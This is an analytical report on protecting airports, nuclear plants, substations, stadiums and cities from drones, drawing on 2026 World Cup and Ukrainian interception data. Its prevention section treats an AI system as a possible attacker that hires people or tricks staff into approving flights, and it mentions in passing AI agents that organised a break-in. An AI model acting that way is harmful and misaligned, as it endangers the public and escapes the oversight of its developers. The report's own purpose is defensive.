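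| Gaps in detection are a barrier | Seven in ten | 16 |
| No authority to act, even against a clear threat | Six in ten | 14 |
| Difficulty integrating systems | 48% | 11 |
| Training and preparedness are a barrier | 35% | 8 |
| No formal counter-drone plan | 17% | 4 |

The finding in the headline, that airports lack plans, therefore rests on about four respondents, some of whom may not run airports. Even if the sample were random, four out of 23 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 5% to 39%. DroneShield also has a commercial interest in reporting detection gaps. The answers about authority are easier to believe, because they match the law in most countries.

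DroneShield rated 13 of the operators as "prepared", but warns in its report that the label is relative. Five others had set objectives but lacked the capability to meet them. For these five, a rehearsal with the local police might help more than another sensor, since it would show which parts of the plan they can't yet carry out.

### What nuclear plants must do about drones

At a nuclear plant, the priority is to keep the reactor and the spent fuel intact and cooled. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fact sheet *Drones and Nuclear Power Plant Security* (2025) notes that the plants are hardened structures built to withstand hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes. That is reassuring against a camera drone carrying a kilogram or two, but less so in wartime, when a long-range drone can carry a warhead of up to 90 kg. The hole a drone made in the Chernobyl shelter doesn't show whether one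 could breach a modern reactor building, because the shelter is a comparatively light steel arch and modern reactors sit inside thick concrete.

American nuclear plants must be able to defeat a "design basis threat", a set of attacker characteristics, equipment and tactics that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines. After a two-year review, the NRC said in 2019 that it would not require plants to defend against drones, according to NucNet (2019). The physicist Edwin Lyman called the decision irresponsible in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Decision Leaves U.S. Nuclear Plants Vulnerable to Terrorist Drones*, and argued that it ignored the wide range of threats that drones pose.

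Lyman's criticism is strongest for threats other than a direct hit on the reactor. Someone planning a ground attack can use a drone to watch guards and fences, and concrete doesn't prevent that. But plants would have difficulty meeting a duty to defeat drones while the law forbids their guards to stop them.

The NRC has required nuclear plants to report suspicious drone flights since 2024. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Suspicious activity reports* gives a plant up to four hours after discovering a flight to assess it and, if it looks suspicious, report it. The plant calls the local police first, then the FBI, the NRC and finally the local FAA control tower. Many of the flights in the NRC's log lasted ten minutes or less, so the calls are mainly useful for spotting patterns of surveillance.

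Moltzen (2026), in *NRC Records*, counts 67 drone reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in a log released by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or between two and three a month for the whole country. One describes five drones within 100 feet (30 m) of a reactor. The reports vary greatly in quality. In March 2026 staff at the Byron plant in Illinois saw a drone late in the evening, and about an hour later guards and police identified two more. That report is fairly strong because it has several independent witnesses. A report of four or five drones two to three miles away is weaker, because it describes red and green lights, which ordinary aeroplanes also carry.

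Few of the drones seem to have been identified. The log entries from 2025 and 2026 typically end with the status "Closed Unresolved". In The War Zone's *Nuclear Power Plants Report Massive Uptick In Drone Sightings*, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) spokesman said that the agency passes reports to the FBI and others but doesn't investigate them itself. He also said that reporting was voluntary before January 2024, so some of the increase since then may come from the new rule rather than more drones. According to NRC slides, the agency knew of no specific, credible drone threat to an American nuclear plant.

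The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's mock attacks also give little reassurance about drones. In 2025 the commission ran 33 exercises at power plants and one fuel facility, and the defenders were effective in 30 of them, according to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. In each exercise, an opposing force with the characteristics of the design basis threat simulates an attack. The results are useful evidence about guards fighting intruders, but they would be evidence about drones only if the attackers flew some.

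Nuclear plant owners will lead the drills after 2028 at the latest, with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) observing, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). In June 2026 the NRC (2026) also proposed looser and more flexible security rules, which it expects to save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Lyman says that under the proposal owners could dismiss their armed response forces and rely on local police.

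If he is right, the proposal would matter for drone defense even though the guards can't shoot drones down. Guards are usually the ones who notice a drone, and they can look for its pilot outside the fence long before police arrive. The proposal also covers the rules on notifying the NRC of security events, so plants should check the final version for changes to their reporting duties.

### Who guards a substation

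Transformers at a substation usually stand in the open behind a fence, so an attacker has much less to get through than at a reactor. Both known sabotage attempts with drones in the United States targeted substations. An attack on a substation is also likely to do less harm than one on a reactor, because substations contain no radioactive material and grid operators plan to maintain power after losing any single large component. The danger grows if an attack damages several important substations at once.

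The United States has tens of thousands of substations, and most have no staff on site. They usually rely on a fence and on police who are some distance away. Operators at a control room elsewhere receive the alarms and call the police or send a technician. After gunfire damaged 17 transformers at a California substation in 2013, federal regulators ordered owners of the most important sites to assess physical threats and write security plans. The owners choose the measures, so many sites have no guards.

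Electric utilities aren't sure what federal help they would get during a drone attack. In November 2025, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, held its GridEx VIII exercise, whose scenario included a coordinated attack by a foreign state. According to Utility Dive, NERC's report found "growing concern" among grid owners about drone attacks and about their ability to protect critical equipment. NERC wants federal agencies to consolidate their guidance on drones and explain what support a utility could expect during an attack, the trade publication Unmanned Airspace reports. Exercises are useful for finding this kind of confusion, though they can't show how likely an attack is.

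A drone sensor at an unstaffed site can give the control room a few minutes to prepare for a loss of power and can record evidence for an investigation, but it can't bring the police any faster. A leaflet from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory recommends that owners first record legitimate flights to learn what normal traffic looks like. This is sensible for utilities, since many inspect their lines with their own drones. The leaflet also advises owners to share drone data with the police and write a response and recovery plan.

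Flight restrictions could soon help both kinds of power site. A private owner now needs a government sponsor to obtain a restriction, according to the law firm Venable (2026). In May 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (2026) proposed letting owners of critical infrastructure in 16 sectors apply directly. Applicants would have to describe the drone traffic over their site, its vulnerable equipment and what they have already done to protect it. The agency estimates that if more than 9,000 sites obtained restrictions, the annual cost would be $21 million to $31 million, which is at most about $3,400 per site.

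For that price, an owner would get a restricted zone on a map but no power to detect or stop drones. The FAA expects the main benefit to come from law-abiding pilots staying away. The remaining flights would then be more suspicious, but only to a limited extent, because many commercial operators could still cross an ordinary zone if they broadcast Remote ID, took the shortest practicable time and notified the site. Guards would need to have those notifications at hand when an alarm came in.

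### Stadiums and the 2026 World Cup

A stadium puts tens of thousands of people in the open for a few hours at a known time. This makes the crowd vulnerable, but it also lets police concentrate officers and equipment there. The largest test of stadium protection so far was the 2026 men's football World Cup, with 78 matches in 11 American cities.

For the 2026 FIFA World Cup, the FAA imposed nearly 250 temporary flight restrictions over stadiums, fan festivals, team hotels and training grounds, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026). Ground intercept teams of federal and local officers waited near the venues. Fox 5 Atlanta's *Federal agents target unauthorized drones flying over FIFA World Cup venues* reports that agents detected nearly 1,600 unauthorised drones and seized more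 than 700. The agents used Remote ID to find the pilots' exact positions and confiscated their equipment.

This work took many people in Dallas. FedScoop's *Drones in Dallas* reports that the city's police had nine drones of their own, eight docked at fire stations and one at the fan festival. When a police drone spotted an intruding drone, it could help the FBI find the pilot. Officers then spoke to the pilot to judge the motive, and the FBI decided what to do, sometimes with help from federal air marshals. Joe Rothrock, who runs the FBI's Dallas office, said that judging how much of a threat each drone posed took "a significant number of law enforcement resources". Officers from all the agencies worked in one operations centre throughout the tournament.

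In Atlanta, the FBI led the teams, which combined FAA staff who knew about drones and city police familiar with the streets. CBS News' *Nearly 100 drones seized during Atlanta's FIFA World Cup events* reports that the FBI assigned about 300 people to World Cup security in the area, although many had other duties, such as background checks. Kansas City's police had jammers as well as sensors, according to Small Wars Journal's *Counter-UAS Operations at the World Cup* (2026).

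| City | Drones seized | Period | What happened to the pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 95 | Whole tournament | Tickets and court dates; one arrest |
| Dallas | More than 90 | Until its semi-final | Criminal complaint against at least one |
| Los Angeles | 59 | Whole tournament | Not broken down |
| Kansas City | 16 of 22 detected | First part of the tournament | At least five federal criminal citations |

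The Los Angeles figure comes from *59 drones were seized by authorities in LA during World Cup* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026). The totals differ slightly between accounts, and *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (Putman, 2026) gives the number detected as more than 1,600. By either count, the authorities seized fewer than half of the drones they detected, and they have not explained what happened to the other 900 or so. Some pilots probably landed and left before a team reached them.

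No agency appears to have published how many drones it stopped in the air. Accounts from the host cities mostly describe officers going to the pilot. In CBS News' *FBI remains on the lookout for unauthorized drones*, an FBI agent said agents could also take control of a drone but declined to explain how. The number stopped in the air could therefore be anything from a handful to several hundred.

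The operation is strong evidence that careless pilots are common, that many don't know about flight restrictions, and that a well-staffed team can find hundreds of them. News of the seizures didn't keep them away. After Flying magazine reported more than 300 seizures during the tournament, officers seized about 400 more drones.

It is much weaker evidence about attackers, who are unlikely to broadcast Remote ID. Nobody knows how many non-broadcasting drones the sensors missed, so the 1,600 detections can't be used to calculate a detection rate. The lack of an attack doesn't prove the defence was good, since an attack on any one match was already very unlikely.

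The count does help show how rare hostile drones are. With no known attacks among about 1,600 detected drones, the true attack rate could plausibly be as high as roughly 0.2%, well below the 1.3% that the earlier Super Bowl figures allowed. This limit applies only to drones like those the sensors detected.

Ground teams are also too slow to stop an attack already under way. A team 2 km from the pilot, averaging 30 km/h through match-day traffic, needs four minutes to arrive, more than twice the 100 seconds the stadium might have. The teams work against hobbyists because hobbyists keep their drones hovering to film and often stay in one place themselves.

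During an attack, the commander would have to decide what to tell the crowd. Moving people under the stands or another solid roof would usually be safer than sending them all to the exits, especially since attackers may want an evacuation, as in the alleged UFC plot. Staff need to rehearse this because there is no time to work it out during an alarm.

### What the grants paid for

Congress set aside $500 million in 2025 for state and local governments to buy counter-drone equipment. The U.S. Department of Transportation says the first $250 million went to World Cup host cities and states. Kansas City had $14 million in federal funding for its operation. FedScoop gives a total of nearly $900 million, but that also covers general security and information sharing.

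The first $250 million works out to about $357,000 for each of the 700 drones seized. This overstates the lasting cost because cities will reuse the equipment, but it also leaves out the federal officers' wages. It is still a high price for catching hobbyists, many of whom might have stayed away if they had known the rules. Whether the money was well spent depends on how well the equipment would work against an attacker, which the tournament didn't test.

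An ordinary league match will rarely have this much help. Its organisers can still copy the cheaper parts, such as telling spectators about the flight ban when they buy tickets, installing a Remote ID receiver, and deciding with the police who will go to the pilot.

### Why a city can't cover its whole sky

A city has no fence, and somebody can launch a drone from inside it. To protect every street, defenders would need to cover the whole area. If each sensor or weapon covers a circle of radius r, and the circles have to overlap so that they leave no gaps, the number needed for an area A is at least about:

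N = 1.21 × A ÷ (πr²)

Halving the range therefore quadruples the number. The table applies the formula to an imaginary city of 800 km², about the size of New York. The ranges are illustrative.

| Equipment | Radius covered | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Radar with a clear view | 3 km | 35 |
| Radar among tall buildings | 1 km | 308 |
| Jammer or takeover system | 2 km | 77 |
| Interceptor drone, ready to launch | 1.6 km | 121 |
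| Net gun | 100 m | About 31,000 |

The distance the interceptor can cover depends on the time available as well as its speed. If the defenders have 60 seconds left when they decide to act, and launching takes 20 seconds, an interceptor flying at 40 m/s can reach 1.6 km. Keeping one operator on duty at each of the 121 launch points would take at least 508 people, while the FBI had trained only 61 local officers nationwide by July 2026. Each point would also have only one interceptor, so two drones arriving together would defeat it.

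Protecting 20 selected sites at the same staffing level would take 84 people. That is still a lot, but a large police force could manage it for a few weeks, and it could protect fewer sites on quiet days. The list of sites should change with the schedule of events, because a stadium needs a team on match day but hardly needs one when empty, while a major hospital or government building always has people inside.

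Sensing through existing mobile-phone masts could make wide detection much cheaper, but it would not reduce the number of interceptors needed. The defences needed change more when the threat is long-range drones, because a city that gets several minutes' warning from a national network can cover the whole 800 km² with fast interceptors sent from one base over a radius of 20 km. There is no such warning for a small drone launched a few streets away.

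Governments can also temporarily ban civilian drone flights. Denmark did so nationwide for several days in autumn 2025, while European leaders met in Copenhagen. A ban reduces the number of harmless drones that police have to check, though it won't stop an attacker. Bans become more disruptive as deliveries, inspections and emergency services come to depend on drones, so a city can impose one for a summit but not for a whole football season.

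## How civilian protection differs from military point defence

Point defence protects one site against weapons in the last part of their flight. An army at war uses it as the final layer of a much deeper defence. By the time a Shahed comes within range of the guns around a Ukrainian power station, other crews may have been trying to stop it for an hour or more. A civilian site in peacetime has at most the final layer, and usually only the part that detects drones.

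### The layers a long-range drone meets

An hour is plenty of time if the defenders know that a drone is coming, but early warning was the first problem Ukraine had to solve. The drones flew beneath the radar horizon of most air-defence sites, according to RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine’s Air Defences*, a commentary from a London defence think tank. Because the Earth curves, a radar can detect a low-flying drone only within a distance, in kilometres, of about:

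radar horizon = 4.1 × (√h_radar + √h_drone)

A radar 10 m above the ground can detect a drone flying at 100 m only within 54 km, a distance a Shahed covers in 18 minutes. A more powerful radar doesn't extend this range, because the Earth's curvature blocks the signal. Ukraine therefore links many radars with its network of microphones, so that crews along a drone's route know what is heading towards them.

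Electronic-warfare crews can then jam or spoof satellite navigation far from the target, where these methods work best. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* cites an Institute for the Study of War estimate that jamming and spoofing accounted for almost half of lost drones over two months. The estimate predates the mass use of jet-powered drones, so it is a poor guide to current results.

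Aircraft can fly out to meet the drones. Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively — and affordably* (2026) describes helicopters and converted transport planes armed with machine guns, and Western fighters that have destroyed well over 2,500 drones. F-16 pilots use cannon and cheap rockets to save missiles, but they have to fly close enough that fragments from an exploding drone can hit the aircraft. Justin Bronk of RUSI warns that the fighters are using up flying hours at a rate Ukraine cannot sustain. He wants to reserve the fighters for shooting down cruise missiles, which few cheaper weapons can reliably stop.

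Small teams with guns, short-range weapons and interceptor drones stop most of the propeller-driven drones. Ukraine spreads these teams far behind the front and the border. It uses its most expensive missiles, such as the Patriot, only as a last resort, because it needs them against ballistic missiles. The Ukrainian General Staff didn't list lasers among the forces it credited for its results in late November 2026.

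No single layer has to be very good. If four layers each stop half of the drones that reach them, about 6% get through, compared with half at a site with only one such layer.

| Layer | Military defence at war | Civilian site in peacetime | Why the site lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant warning | Linked radars and microphones across the country | Sensors that reach a few kilometres | Needs a national network, and armies rarely share their tracks |
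| Electronic warfare | Crews jam satellite navigation over wide areas | Trained police may jam or take over some drones | Aircraft, phone networks and power companies use the same signals |
| Aircraft | Fighters, helicopters and gunships | None | Only a state can run them |
| Interceptor drones | Thousands of launches a month | Almost none | Law, shortage of pilots, falling debris |
| Guns | Mobile teams along the route | None | Bullets and shells land outside the fence |
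| Missiles | Used sparingly, mainly against other missiles | None | Law, price, falling debris |
| Lasers | Few in service | None | Price, danger to pilots |

### Ukraine's interception rates

The share of Russian drones that Ukraine stopped fell during 2025, recovered in the spring of 2026, and fell again when jet-powered drones arrived in large numbers. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, puts the interception rate at 98% in February 2025 and 80% in October. It counted about 56,700 Russian air attacks in 2025, nearly all by long-range drones, up from 13,300 in 2024. *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026) reports a rise from 80.2% in December to 90% in March.

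Interceptor drones probably explain much of the recovery. The air force said that by early 2026 they accounted for one in three aerial targets destroyed over Ukraine, and the commander-in-chief said they accounted for more than 70% of Shaheds brought down over Kyiv in February (both reported by Military Times). In *A war of drones* (2026), Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi found that interceptor sorties rose by almost 55% from February to March. In May the defence minister said that the rate at which interceptor drones stopped Shaheds had doubled in four months (Interfax-Ukraine, *Shahed interception rate by interceptor drones doubles over past four months*, 2026).

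Interceptors destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones "of various types" in May, when Russia launched about 8,100 long-range ones, according to *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026* (2026). The 3,500 may include small reconnaissance aircraft, so these figures do not show what share of the long-range drones interceptors stopped.

Russia then launched around 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July. They fly at 370 to more than 500 km/h, too fast for many interceptors, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is firing more missiles and drones than Ukraine can stop* (2026). The same article puts Ukraine's overall interception rate for July at 86.6%. The Sting interceptor has brought down some of the jet-powered Geran-3s, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, but the advantage Ukraine gained in the spring shrank within weeks.

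Ukraine's General Staff now publishes separate interception rates for conventional and jet-powered drones. UA.NEWS's *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) gives 89% for conventional Shaheds and 66% for jet-powered ones. In the week of 22–28 November, the rates were 91% for conventional drones and decoys and 77.4% for jet-powered drones, according to UA.NEWS's *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

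| Period | Published by | What the count covers | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung | Long-range drones | 98% |
| October 2025 | Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung | Long-range drones | 80% |
| December 2025 | Kossov | Drones | 80.2% |
| March 2026 | Kossov | Drones | 90% |
| July 2026 | Euromaidan Press | Drones | 86.6% |
| October 2026 | General Staff | Shahed-type attack drones, no decoys | 75% |
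| 22–28 November 2026 | General Staff | Attack drones and decoys | 83% |

The last two rows overstate the improvement, because only the November figure includes decoys. The rates for jet-powered drones are a fairer comparison, and they improved. But a single week is weak evidence of a trend. On the night after that week, Ukraine stopped 101 of 140 drones, or 72%.

### Results in the 2026 Iran war

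The United Arab Emirates reported slightly better results against Iran. By 6 March, a week into the war, its defence ministry had counted 1,184 drones, of which 1,110 (94%) were intercepted and 74 fell inside the country, according to Dawn's *UAE intercepts 9 missiles, 109 drones* (2026). The rate may have been rising, since the ministry's totals from two days earlier, in The Media Line's *UAE Tallies 189 Ballistic Missiles and 941 Drones Since Iran’s Retaliation Began*, imply that the country intercepted 234 of the next 243 drones (96%).

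The Emirates had fighter aircraft in the air, and drones from Iran mostly have to cross the Gulf, where there are no hills to hide them and few people below. Israel had even more distance in which to intercept drones during its previous war with Iran, in June 2025, when it claimed to have stopped more than 99% of over 1,000 drones. Neither result is a good guide to how well defences would stop a small drone launched a few streets from a stadium.

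American bases in the region fared worse. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Fears Drone Attacks on U.S. and Foreign Bases*, reports that a missile and drone attack on 28 February destroyed US Navy facilities in Bahrain, and that missiles disabled an air operations centre in Qatar. His account relies heavily on two unnamed officials, and missiles may have done most of the damage. Even so, it suggests that point defence does not reliably protect even well-armed sites from attack by a state.

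### Why nobody knows the true rates

A defender knows how many drones its sensors detected, which may be fewer than the enemy launched. Any drone that nobody saw is missing from the total, so the published interception rate is too high.

Decoys make the rates harder to interpret. In December 2025 Russia launched 5,131 Shahed-type drones, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the rest were decoys, according to Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. If Ukraine stopped 80.2% of the total, about 1,016 got through. Ukraine would have stopped only 67% of the strike drones if all of those 1,016 were strike drones, and 100% if they were all decoys. The official rate alone can't show where in that range the true figure lies, but it is probably nearer 80%, since CSIS's *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October* puts the share of Shaheds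 that hit at 15–20% in 2025.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026) says that Ukrainian units film every hit and a government defence-technology body verifies the video. This makes invented hits less likely but doesn't reveal drones that nobody engaged. Jamming is harder to film because a jammed drone may crash unseen. Even careful counts can be confusing. The ministry's *Ukraine’s air defense intercepted more than 4,600 aerial targets in August* (2026) lists categories that add up to 5,359.

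Russian figures are much less useful. Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026) adds up the defence ministry's daily reports and counts more than 122,000 Ukrainian drones shot down in 2026. Outsiders can't verify that total, and the ministry doesn't say how many drones got through, so nobody can calculate an interception rate. An AP report in Business Standard, *Russia says it shot down record 1,336 Ukrainian drones in overnight attacks* (2026), quotes Thomas Withington of RUSI, whose rule of thumb is that 10% get through. If that held on the night Russia claimed to have shot down 1,336, about 150 drones reached their targets.

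### Why a high rate can still mean heavy damage

Damage depends on how many drones get through, and in a large attack many do even when the interception rate is high. At a 90% interception rate, five drones get through in an attack by 50, and 50 get through in an attack by 500. In the November week when Ukraine stopped 83% of drones, about 325 got through, 255 of them jet-powered (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*).

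The chance that a site escapes without a hit falls quickly as more drones attack it. Suppose ten drones head for a power station and the defence stops each one independently with the same probability. If that probability is 98%, the rate Ukraine reported in February 2025, the station escapes without a hit 82% of the time. At 90% it escapes 35% of the time, and at 80% only 11%.

Not every drone that gets through air defences hits something valuable. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), 722 drones got past Ukraine's defences in April 2026 and Russia hit 595 targets. Missiles may have caused some of those hits. But large sites are hard to miss. Although Russia has strengthened the defences around its refineries, Ukrainian drones keep setting refineries on fire, including one in Omsk, about 2,500 km from the border. Withington attributes this partly to the refineries' size. Falling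 debris can also start fires, as it did at Fujairah.

### The cost of stopping a cheap drone

The cost-exchange ratio is what a defender spends to stop a weapon, divided by what the attacker paid for it. Published prices for a Shahed range from about $35,000 (Military Times) to $50,000–70,000 (Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month*, 2026). Frontliner also prices a Gerbera decoy at $2,000–3,000. The table assumes one missile per drone. For interceptor drones, it uses $16,800 per drone destroyed, which allows for failed sorties.

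| Means | Against a $35,000 Shahed | Against a $70,000 Shahed | Against a $2,500 decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile, $3 million | 86 to 1 | 43 to 1 | 1,200 to 1 |
| NASAMS missile, $1 million | 29 to 1 | 14 to 1 | 400 to 1 |
| Interceptor drones, $16,800 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 | 7 to 1 |

Even interceptor drones cost more than the decoys they shoot down. Decoys make up 35–40% of large attacks, according to Frontliner. If 40% of an attack consists of $2,500 decoys and the rest of $35,000 Shaheds, the average target costs $22,000. The defender's cost advantage is then fairly small, which makes cheap decoys worth building for the attacker.

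The ratio leaves out the value of what the defence protects. Suppose a transformer would cost $10 million to replace, an approaching Shahed has a 50% chance of destroying it, and a Patriot has a 90% chance of stopping the Shahed. Firing the Patriot saves $4.5 million on average and costs $3 million, so it is worth doing despite a ratio of 86 to 1. It might also prevent a blackout, which makes the case stronger.

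A country can't keep using Patriots against drones every night. Stopping 5,000 drones a month this way would cost $15 billion, and the country would run out of missiles long before it ran out of money. Each Patriot fired at a drone also leaves one fewer for missiles that nothing else can stop. Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles fell to 17% in April 2026, which the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung links to a shortage of Patriot and other interceptor missiles after heavy use in the Iran war.

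For a civilian site in peacetime, the main cost of defence is staying ready between attacks. If a site spends $500,000 a year on crew and maintenance and faces an armed drone once in 50 years, it spends $25 million on readiness per attack, whether each shot costs $3 or $3,000. Sharing a mobile team among several sites therefore saves far more than choosing cheaper ammunition.

### Drones over military bases at home

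Peacetime incidents at military bases suggest that better equipment alone would not close the gap. In December 2023, unidentified drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia on 17 nights. The Air Force moved some of its F-22 fighters elsewhere but shot nothing down, and nobody has publicly established who flew the drones. The base had some of the world's best fighters, but federal law limited when the military could act against drones at home, and the surrounding airspace was full of civilian aircraft. In 2024, there were about 350 reported drone detections across 100 American military installations.

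In March 2026 officials detected several drones in one night over Fort McNair, the Army base in Washington where the secretaries of state and defence live. FOX 5 DC's *Drones spotted over DC base where Rubio, Hegseth live, raising security concerns* reports that the White House held a meeting about the drones and that officials considered moving the two men. The Army said there was no credible threat. In *Unidentified drones spotted over DC military base* (2026), WTOP could not establish who launched the drones or whether anyone had recovered one. Its sources thought a curious member of the public was as possible a culprit as a terrorist group.

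Fort McNair is about 3 km from Reagan National Airport. Jamming satellite navigation or shooting at a drone there could endanger an airliner on its approach, and that risk is hard to justify when the drone may belong to a tourist. The soldiers therefore had much the same problem as police at a nearby stadium would have.

Jamming can work at a base with more room around it. On 13 November 2026, US forces used electronic jamming, among other measures, to turn back drones approaching a British air base that hosts US fighters, according to US officials cited in Slashdot's *Six Drones 'Swarmed' a US Army Base In the UK* (2026). This suggests that at least some of the drones relied on radio or satellite signals.

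The American rules have since loosened. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that commanders could act against drones beyond the fence line and could treat unauthorised surveillance of a protected site as a threat. A month later, the destruction of the border agency's drone near Fort Hancock showed that commanders still have to identify a drone before shooting at it.

### Equipment, law and tolerance of accidents

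Against long-range drones, civilian operators differ from the military mainly in equipment. Even if the law let a power company shoot at Shaheds, the company would lack a national warning network, aircraft and a supply of interceptors. Ukrainian front-line units received more than 1,500 interceptor drones a day in December and January, according to Military Times. No utility could pay for a defence on that scale, and few would need one.

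For defence against small drones, law and the risk of accidents limit civilians more than access to equipment does. American police forces could buy much of the equipment, but the law bars most of them from using it. Much of that law exists because societies accept very few accidents in peacetime.

Ukraine has good reason to tolerate more risk to people on the ground. In the last full week of November it stopped nearly 1,600 drones, about as many as sensors detected at the World Cup. Suppose that one interception in 200 seriously injures somebody on the ground. Shooting down either group would then seriously injure about eight people. Those injuries would be justified in Ukraine, because over half the drones that week were jet-powered attack drones and a warhead can kill many people. At the World Cup, shooting down the drones would have injured as many people without preventing any known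 attack.

A civilian commander must also plan for panic, while soldiers defending an ammunition depot can concentrate on the drone. Devin Kowalski, who runs the FBI's critical-incident group, told reporters that planners must consider a drone dropping a harmless substance on a crowd, according to DefenseScoop, because the fear alone could cause a stampede.

Some legal limits are stricter than the accident risk requires. Using a net or an interceptor drone over an empty field beside a substation endangers almost nobody, yet local police probably can't use either under their own authority. Allowing trained officers to use physical methods at remote sites would close part of the gap with military defence at little risk. Near airports and crowds, changing the law would help much less unless the equipment also became safer or officers got better at identifying drones.

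### Military tools in civilian use

Several military methods moved closer to civilian use in 2026, each with new restrictions.

| Tool | New use in 2026 | What had to change |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming and takeover | Trained local police in the United States | Federal training, approved models, permission to transmit |
| Lasers | US soldiers in shared airspace on the Mexican border | Automatic shut-off near aircraft, agreement with the FAA |
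| Guns and interceptor drones | Company air-defence teams in Ukraine | Air force command over each team |

Jamming and takeover have passed most fully to the police, because local officers now decide for themselves when to use them. Soldiers still operate the Army's lasers. Defense Secretary Hegseth said that the border deployment showed lasers "can be deployed rapidly and safely alongside civilian aviation", according to DefenseScoop, but the government ran its safety tests only after the El Paso closure.

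Ukraine's company teams have gone furthest in using physical weapons, and Euromaidan Press reports that one team has shot down a jet-powered Shahed. That is impressive for a private team, since the armed forces missed about a third of these drones in October.

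## Preventing launch and limiting damage

Site owners who are not allowed to shoot at drones can still benefit from measures that make a launch less likely or a hit less harmful. Most ways of preventing a launch assume a human attacker who fears arrest and has to buy things and talk to people, so they would be somewhat less effective against an AI system. A concrete wall works equally well whether a person or an AI system sent the drone.

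### Explosives, purchases and informants

Drones are easy to buy, but the explosives to arm them are much harder to get. In the United States, a buyer of commercial explosives needs a federal licence or permit, and the people who run a licensed company must give fingerprints and pass background checks. The European Union bars the general public from buying certain chemicals above set concentrations. Businesses can still buy them, but the seller must check the identity of the business's representative and ask what the chemicals are for.

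European sellers must also report suspicious transactions in these chemicals within 24 hours. A similar rule would work poorly for drones, because film crews, farmers and roof inspectors buy them routinely. If shops reported every customer who bought three drones, most reports would be about legitimate buyers and would waste police time.

An AI system might open an account, file a company's paperwork and answer a seller's written questions. It has no fingerprints or passport, so it would need a person to pass stricter checks that require them, and the authorities would then have that person's name.

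Police informants are useful only if attackers talk, as Philippi and the alleged UFC plotters did. An AI system has no relatives who might report it, but the people it hires might go to the police. Its planning may also leave records on its developer's servers. Investigators used such records to work out how OpenAI's agents had organised the Hugging Face break-in, but only afterwards. To prevent an attack, somebody would have to read the records in time, and a model running on private hardware may leave none that its developer can see.

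### Flight limits built into drones

DJI, a Chinese company with about 70% of the world drone market, introduced built-in flight limits in 2013. The drone compared its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the pilot and blocked entry to restricted airspace (Fortune, 2015).

On 13 January 2025 DJI replaced its blocks on flying in American no-fly zones with warnings. DJI (2025) announced that its apps would show the former no-fly zones as "Enhanced Warning Zones", based on FAA data. According to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*, pilots now decide for themselves whether to fly on, even near airports and power plants. DJI had made a similar change in the European Union in 2024.

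DJI says its geofencing system was voluntary and meant to educate pilots, not to enforce the law. The FAA does not require manufacturers to build in geofencing, according to Jalopnik's *DJI Will No Longer Stop You From Flying Your Drone Over Airports*. Tom's Guide's *DJI will stop restricting its drones from flying over sensitive areas* quotes a company spokesperson as saying there was "no evidence of increased risk" in Europe. Counts of intrusions before and after the change would make that claim more convincing. DJI has a reasonable practical argument, since geofencing also grounds police and inspectors who have permission to fly until somebody unlocks their drones.

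The change was still a loss for site owners. If DJI made 70% of the nearly 1,600 unauthorised drones detected during the World Cup, a block covering the stadium restrictions could have kept out about 1,100 without any officer searching for a pilot. The number is uncertain because DJI's share in America may differ from its global share.

DJI's flight blocks did not stop every intrusion. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) reports that a DJI drone weighing less than 250 grams damaged the wing of an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles fires. The damage occurred in the week before DJI removed the blocks, so their removal did not cause it.

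A block in the drone's software would stop an AI pilot as readily as a human one, but a warning works only if the pilot wants to obey the rules. Neither affects a home-built drone that lacks the software.

### Security of commercial fleets

Drone companies are moving away from using one pilot per drone. Butler and colleagues expect several operators, some of them software, to share control of a large fleet. They warn that an intruder who intercepted a single link could in theory compromise every drone in the fleet. They also say that developers have built autonomous flight software without considering security, and that an attacker may be able to fake Remote ID broadcasts. Defenders should therefore not clear a drone based on its broadcast alone.

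The same workshop report recommends end-to-end encryption, identity checks that do not depend on one central authority, and stricter checks in restricted airspace. It estimates that the new security methods will take roughly three to seven years to develop.

Fleet owners can take simpler precautions now, such as requiring a second person to approve any flight off the usual routes and cutting power to the docking stations when no flights are due. A hand-operated power switch is especially useful because an intruder can't operate it over a network. An AI system could still try to trick an employee into approving a flight, so staff should confirm unusual requests through a separate channel.

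| Measure | Does it assume a human attacker? | What remains if an AI system works through accounts, companies or hired people |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives licensing | Yes, a buyer with an identity | A real person still has to pass the checks |
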